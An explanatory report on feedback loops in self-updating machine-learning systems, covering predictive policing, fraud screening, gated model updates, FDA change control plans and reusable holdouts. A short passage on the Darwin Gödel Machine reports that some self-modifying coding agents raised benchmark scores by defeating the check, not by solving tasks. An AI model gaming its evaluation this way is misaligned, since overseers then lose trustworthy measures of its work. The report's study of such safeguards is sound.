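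Discarding faulty rewards can matter as much as adding correct ones. Training only on the 20% of problems with true labels worked better than also training on the rest with majority votes as labels. This was true whether the problems to label were chosen at random or by any of three other methods.

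## Observing outcomes at random in policing and fraud screening

A learner can also go wrong when every label it receives is correct. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and officers on patrol discover crime only where they go. The model that guides these decisions also determines which outcomes enter its next training set, so its data tend to confirm its earlier choices. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, one round of retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the one trained on full data as the set of possible models allows. The usual remedy is to observe some outcomes at random.

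### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, colored according to which of two districts it happened in. Each day, the model draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to the matching district. It then puts the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, adds another of the same color.

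The table shows a possible start when both districts have the same amount of crime and the officer finds a crime on every visit.

| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of a patrol in A | District patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | |

Nothing pulls the patrols back toward an even split. If A gets 67% of them, it also supplies 67% of the new records on average, so the loop gain is 1. The share eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. Starting from one ball each, every final share is equally likely. If the old records contain 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, A's final share averages 60% even though crime is equal in both, and it ends between 55% and 65% about two thirds of the time.

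When two districts' crime rates differ, even if they are as close as 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, but this can take an extremely long time. At those rates, if the districts start with equal counts, the safer district's count must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the other district holds 90% of the combined count.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents to the district with the second most, and then to a randomly chosen district. They ran each comparison 1,000 times, simulating 1,000 days in each run. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, which should speed up the runaway feedback, though they report similar results when no balls disappear.

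| | Top district and runner-up | Top district and random district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Top district's share of estimated crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Top district's eventual share of patrols | 100% | 100% |

The top district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime.

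### Correcting for where police went

The correction by Ensign and colleagues discards some discovered incidents before they reach the model. With two districts, it keeps each incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 90 of 100 patrols, B gets 10, and half the patrols in each district find a crime. Officers record 45 incidents in A and 5 in B. The filter keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, or 4.5 from each on average.

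In general, if a and b are the two shares of patrols and λ is a district's crime rate, the expected numbers of new records are

A: a × λ(A) × b

B: b × λ(B) × a.

The factor ab is the same for both, so records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates, however patrols are currently split. In Hardt's retraining model, the correction removes the feedback and keeps the independent signal. Old records then gradually lose their influence. In the simulation, the corrected urns appeared to converge to the right shares.

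The filter keeps only 9 of the 50 incidents in the example, and it would keep about 2% if A got 99% of patrols. Inverse-probability weighting instead keeps every incident and divides its count by the probability of a visit to its district. Each incident in A then counts as 1.11 and each in B as 10, which gives 50 for each district. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a version of this method, which statisticians have long used for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

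Both versions require every district to have a known, nonzero chance of a patrol. Ensign and colleagues met this condition by choosing the district at random in proportion to its predicted crime. But they describe PredPol, a commercial system, as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions. An area that never gets a patrol produces no discovered incidents, so weighting cannot correct for the missing data.

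They also tested the filter on PredPol's prediction method in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Patrol shares varied wildly between runs without the filter, but with it the shares still fluctuated around the right values.

The correction also assumes that a visit is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either district. If officers record more of what they see in A, the filter will treat the extra records as extra crime.

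#### Incidents reported by the public

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports limit runaway feedback. If reports and discoveries both reflect true crime rates and have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the top district 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7% in the first comparison, and 65.9% instead of 61.0% in the second. These errors are modest, but the first figure rises to 78% when reports have only 10% of the weight.

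The correction filters only the discovered incidents, because patrols don't determine which crimes residents report. It also gives full weight to reports from the district without a patrol, to make up for the discoveries missing there.

Public reports can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less crime. Randomizing patrols would not correct this skew. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when reports or discoveries don't follow true crime rates.

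Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore, including both discovered and reported crimes. Feedback affected both PredPol and ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was more accurate on average than hot-spot policing in seven of eight settings and usually less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods, contrary to earlier findings from Oakland, so the direction of the bias has to be checked in each city.

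### Letting some blocked payments through

A company that screens payments has a similar problem. It eventually learns whether the payments it approved were fraudulent, but it doesn't learn this about the payments it blocked. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how this affected Stripe, which processes online payments. A year after launching a fraud model, Stripe trained a new one the same way on newer data, and it performed much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model's blocking, which had changed the data.

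One shortcut is to count every blocked payment as fraud, which turns wrongly blocked customers into false examples of fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) tested this in an experiment designed to resemble real fraud screening and found that differences in false-alarm rates between groups tended to widen as these errors accumulated.

Stripe instead lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's example, which uses invented numbers, the model blocks 95% of payments that score above 50 and lets the other 5% through.

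| Score | Payments | Known outcomes | Known fraud | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each flagged payment let through at random had a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so it is given a weight of 20. With these weights, the model would have caught an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without them, the estimate would be 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%. Stripe also uses the weights to train the next model, and it can test any number of new models or thresholds on the same data.

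The share of payments let through can also vary with the score. Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. A payment with a 20% chance of being let through then counts as 5 payments, and one with a 0.01% chance counts as 10,000.

This differs from buying human labels for selected images, because learning the outcome requires taking the risky action. But letting a blocked payment through isn't always a loss. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

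### How much random cases are worth

A small random sample can be more useful than a huge selected one. The travel company Booking.com keeps a control group, a random sample of activity for which it establishes whether fraud occurred. It also has tens of millions of other labeled cases, 10 to 100 times as many as in the control group. In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024) trained fraud models with and without those other cases. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks fraud above legitimate activity.

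| Training data for a standard decision-tree model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Control group only | 0.471 |
| Control group and selected cases | 0.441 |
| The same, with estimated weights | 0.442 |

The weights hardly helped, perhaps because a second model had to estimate each case's chance of getting a label. Stripe sets those chances itself, so it knows them exactly.

The selected cases were still useful for training without fraud labels. Krutikov and colleagues first trained a large neural network to fill in missing details in all the cases, then trained it to detect fraud using only the control group. Its average precision was 0.491. When this second step used 60–70% of the control group, the network roughly matched the decision-tree model trained on the whole group, so this approach could reduce the number of random cases a company needs.

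Random selection can help even without weights. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that learns how strongly two features of a claim indicate fraud. Both true strengths were 1, but the insurer initially guessed 2 and 1. When it always investigated the most suspicious claim, it kept choosing claims with both features at their maximum. Those investigations reveal only the sum of the two strengths, so the estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, it learned the right values. The simulation ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run.

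The insurer didn't need weights because its model had the right form, and varied claims were enough to identify both numbers. Real fraud rarely fits a formula with two features, so this example supports randomizing more strongly than it supports leaving out the weights.

Random cases also show how wrong an evaluation can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,967 small loans that the lender Monedo approved at random in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of normally accepted loans. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. In a separate simulation, tests on previously accepted applicants predicted that about 1% of newly approved loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

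Kozodoi and colleagues also tried a cheaper remedy, giving pseudo-labels to some rejected applicants. In the simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective data. On Monedo's random loans, it lowered the share of bad loans among those the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labeling every rejected applicant "bad" raised that share to 31.4%. Without the random loans, the researchers could not have measured these differences reliably.

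Recommender systems also select their own data, since people can only respond to what they see. In the simulations of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the feedback loop widened the range of products each person bought but generally concentrated total sales on fewer items. In a field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a "sleep reminder" acted as forced exploration, giving the system fresh data that helped correct its inaccurate estimates of users' preferences.

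### What random observation costs

The direct cost depends on how bad the random decisions are. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the system's score by about 0.5%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. The score is only a proxy because the simulation did not measure the full effect on cash collected. Monedo's experiment was more expensive. Its 1,967 random loans produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal loans would have. Those extra bad loans cost roughly $117,000, based on the average loan of $375, 17% interest and 50% loss on default that Kozodoi and colleagues use in their profit estimates.

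Letting fewer cases through saves money but makes the estimates noisier. The table applies different rates to the 80,000 blocked frauds in Manapat's example, assuming each payment passes independently.

| Share let through | Weight of each payment | Frauds let through | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4,000 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 800 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 11% |
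| 0.01% | 10,000 | 8 | 35% |

Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

A thief may try the same card repeatedly, so payments aren't independent. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of passing, a thief who tried ten times would get at least one payment through about 40% of the time. Manapat therefore recommends making a single decision to allow or block a whole payment session.

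The outcomes also arrive late. Cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a charge, so Stripe leaves out roughly the last 60 days of data when it trains a model. Monedo needs at least three months to identify a bad loan. A new kind of fraud can therefore do damage for some time before random observation reveals it.

The hardest limits on experimenting arise when someone else bears the harm. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, the merchant loses the money, so a payment company that experiments may be spending its customers' money. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a borrower who defaults on an experimental loan also ends up with a lower credit score. If Monedo normally accepts 20–40% of applicants, its figures imply that 73–84% of those it turns away would fall behind. Without some random approvals, the lender might never learn that the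 rest would have repaid.

Random patrols are harder to justify. Semsar and colleagues cite research suggesting that police presence often makes White communities feel safer but causes fear and anxiety in Black neighborhoods. Surveys can provide some of the same information without sending more officers. The crime rates in the Oakland simulation, for example, came from public health data on drug use.

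## Testing each update on held-out labels before keeping it

A developer can use reliable labels, whether they come from annotators or from randomly chosen cases, to test updates instead of training on them. Each time the learner produces an update, the developer scores the updated model on the held-out labels, then either accepts the update or returns to the last accepted version.

Unlike training labels, held-out labels never enter the loss, so they affect the model only by determining which updates are kept. If every proposed update makes the model worse, even a perfect test can only preserve the current model. Testing also leaves the loop gain unchanged, so errors grow as fast as before between tests. Its advantage over the resets in RDumb and ASR is that it responds to measured accuracy.

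### How small a decline a gate can detect

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n randomly chosen labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 1.5 percentage points with 400 labels and 1.0 with 900.

Scoring two versions on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because only the examples that exactly one version gets right affect the difference. If a share d of the n test examples are of this kind and the versions are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/n). With 900 labels, this error is 1.0 point at d = 9% and 0.3 points at d = 1%.

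A slowly drifting model can still pass many gates. Suppose each update lowers a model's true accuracy by 0.3 points, starting from 90%, and the gate rejects any candidate that scores more than 2 points below its reference. The table shows the chance of rejection when the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1 point.

| Updates so far | True accuracy | Rejected if compared with the last version | Rejected if compared with the original |
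|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 4% | 31% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 4% | 84% |
| 20 | 84.0% | 4% | More than 99.9% |

Solving this with more labels is expensive. At d = 9%, it takes 40,000 labels for a loss of 0.3 points to equal two standard errors. Comparing each candidate with a fixed baseline requires no extra labels, but it doesn't protect later gains. A model that had improved from 90% to 95% could lose all five points without falling below the baseline, so the developer needs to compare each candidate with both the baseline and the current model.

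Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that it occurred regularly in simulations when the approval policy did not control its error rate. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such guarantees hold only if the data distribution does not change.

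### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes a check of this kind in its rules for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization before making a significant change to a device. With a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again.

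The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of the planned changes, an assessment of their benefits and risks, and a protocol for making and testing them. The protocol settles the following in advance:

- how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers
- which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining
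- the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria
- how the manufacturer will release updates, inform users and monitor the device in use

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

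One example in the guidance is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without another application, because the plan did not cover it.

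The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan generally breaks US law. The FDA issued a new final version of the guidance in August 2025. Under this version, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), update procedures should describe how the manufacturer will monitor real-world performance, including its plans for rolling back an update.

#### An update that passed

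*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under such a plan. Fibresolve, made by the company IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

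| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure, so the update passed easily. The two versions disagreed on ten patients and, judging from the reported figures, version 2 was right on eight of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the test is only weak evidence that version 2 is better, though it is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse.

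A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases. But with 83 patients who have the disease, an update exactly as good as version 1 would fail a 3-point margin more than half the time, so a stricter gate would need more patients.

#### Running the gate automatically

*AEGIS*, by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), implements a change control plan in software. Their main example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After each batch of new data, AEGIS retrains the model and scores it on a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It then approves the new version, approves it conditionally, refers it to clinicians or rejects it.

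The original model's sensitivity was 72.3%, and a later version reached 80.9%. In one test, the researchers added data from another hospital to the training set for the next version, and sensitivity fell to 70.2%. AEGIS referred the model to clinicians because its sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the original's, though still above the absolute minimum of 66%. The comparison with the original captured only 2.1 points of the 10.7-point drop from the preceding version.

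AEGIS approved the next version even though its sensitivity was lower still, at 69.7%. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of 1.5 points. Afdideh and colleagues designed these tests to trigger particular decisions, so the results show how the software behaves but not how well it would protect patients.

#### Change control plans in 2026

Few manufacturers use change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 17% of the plans, the reported information did not include the modification protocol, which contains the gate.

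Other regulators are also moving toward such plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a new international document on how they may do so, and a proposed reform would introduce the plans for medical devices in the European Union. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. The manufacturer could therefore have to wait for a new authorization even when a learner has found a useful adaptation that passes every test.

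### A coding agent selected by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a looser gate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. The language model's weights never change. Instead, the agent rewrites the program around the model, including its tools and working methods. Each round proceeds as follows:

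1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents attempt further tasks.

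Each parent studies its own test logs before deciding what to change, so the benchmark influences which changes are made as well as which agents are selected. After 80 rounds, the best agents were much better than the first.

| Share of tasks solved | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing problems in Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), the 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
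| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5 when the researchers used the full benchmark. That benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the score on the unused tasks must have been lower still. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 80 equally good agents each had an independent 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the highest score would typically be about 46%.

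Much of the improvement was real, though. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent, although it was never tested on Polyglot during selection. The agent selected on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage with a newer language model, scoring 59.5% against 19.0% for the first agent.

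Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent in the archive scored lower than their parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have discarded both, along with everything later built on them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system without an archive, and it made slower progress. But that system kept each new working version even if the score had fallen. They didn't test one that went back to the parent when the score fell.

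One SWE-bench run of this system took about two weeks and required significant language model fees. Most of the system's work is generating and testing candidates, whereas Tent makes each update with a single gradient step.

An agent can also raise its benchmark score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem, as some reportedly did in a side experiment on reducing made-up tool results. More held-out tasks would not prevent this, because the fault is in the scoring. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

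Newer systems change how selection works or how much the agent can edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This could preserve a version that scores poorly itself but leads to better ones. Hyperagents, a 2026 system described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, which makes it more important to prevent them from changing how they are scored.

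### How a reused test set joins the loop

Each time a gate accepts or rejects an update, it reveals a little about its labels. Suppose a test set has 400 yes-or-no labels, and a developer submits 100 sets of random guesses, learning only whether each set scored above 50%. The developer keeps the sets that passed, reverses every guess in those that failed, and takes a majority vote for each example. The combined answers will score about 65% on this test set, but the same method will score only about 50% on new examples.

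A self-updating learner can overfit to its held-out labels without anyone intending it. Each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, so changes that happen to suit the test examples accumulate. The test score then depends partly on the learner's own history, and the labels are no longer fresh ground truth.

#### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this leakage in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out labels:

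1. It computes a model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it reports the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out labels. It adds random noise to the threshold for "close".
3. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

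Because of the noise, no single held-out example can change the answers much, so the developer can't work out individual labels. With a large enough test set, the answers stay close to the true accuracy even when each model depends on earlier answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that the number of overfitted models Thresholdout can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set, so doubling the labels allows about four times as many.

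Thresholdout's budget lasts longer only when training accuracy is close to held-out accuracy. A classifier that trains on its own pseudo-labels may agree with 99% of them and still misclassify half the images. Nearly every test would then use up some of the budget. To prevent this, the developer would need a second set of correct labels to use in place of the training data.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address the same problem in machine learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit models and see their scores. The Ladder works as follows:

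1. It stores the participant's best published score.
2. It scores each new submission on the held-out labels.
3. If the submission beats the stored score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

With a step of one point and a stored score of 90%, the participant can see at most ten more improvements, however many models they submit. In the guessing example, most submissions would not beat the stored score, so the developer could no longer tell which ones were slightly better than chance.

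*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed to keep the Ladder's error within ε grows as M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts a participant uses. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels, and using ten accounts instead of one takes ten times as many. A developer who tests many branches of a learner separately might need a similar increase in labels.

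The Ladder, used as a gate, blocks slow declines but also slow progress. If each update improves accuracy by 0.3 points, none is likely to pass a one-point step, so the learner returns to the old version each time and loses the gain. A developer could let several updates accumulate before each test. This would also use the test set less often, but it would give harmful updates longer to compound.

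### Test sets that go out of date

Testing an update on old data can lead a learner to reject a correct adaptation. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner. The current model correctly classifies 90% of the old scanner's images but only 75% of the new one's. An adapted model scores 86% and 88%. If all the test images come from the old scanner, the current model scores four points higher, although the adapted one is 13 points better on the images the hospital now produces. The adapted model scores higher overall only when images from the new scanner make up nearly a quarter of the test set. If the acceptance rule allows a 2-point loss, the adapted model passes when they make up about 12%.

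The problem is worse when the correct answers have changed, as when a once harmless payment pattern becomes a sign of fraud. The old labels are then wrong, and the gate favors the model that still matches them.

Fibresolve's 300 test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and the comparison of its two versions appeared in 2026. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, but it could not show how either would perform on images from newer scanners.

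In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will supplement or replace old data. Replacing test data also helps prevent overfitting, because earlier decisions about which updates to keep could not have revealed the new labels. But scores from different test sets are not comparable. If a model scored 90% on the old set and its successor scores 87% on the new one, the new images may simply be harder. The developer therefore has to keep the original model and run it on each new test set.

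A change in the inputs can be a sign that a test set needs replacing. Afdideh and colleagues used AEGIS's measure of data shift to compare batches of patients from two hospitals. With batches of at least 500, the measure detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. It would not detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stayed the same, because that requires new labels.

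Gates also require a distinct update to test. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that current rules require a new check after release when the design changes, but these devices may change continuously or become less accurate without a distinct modification. The discussion paper suggests running benchmark tests and having clinicians review sampled outputs on a regular schedule instead of waiting for an update.
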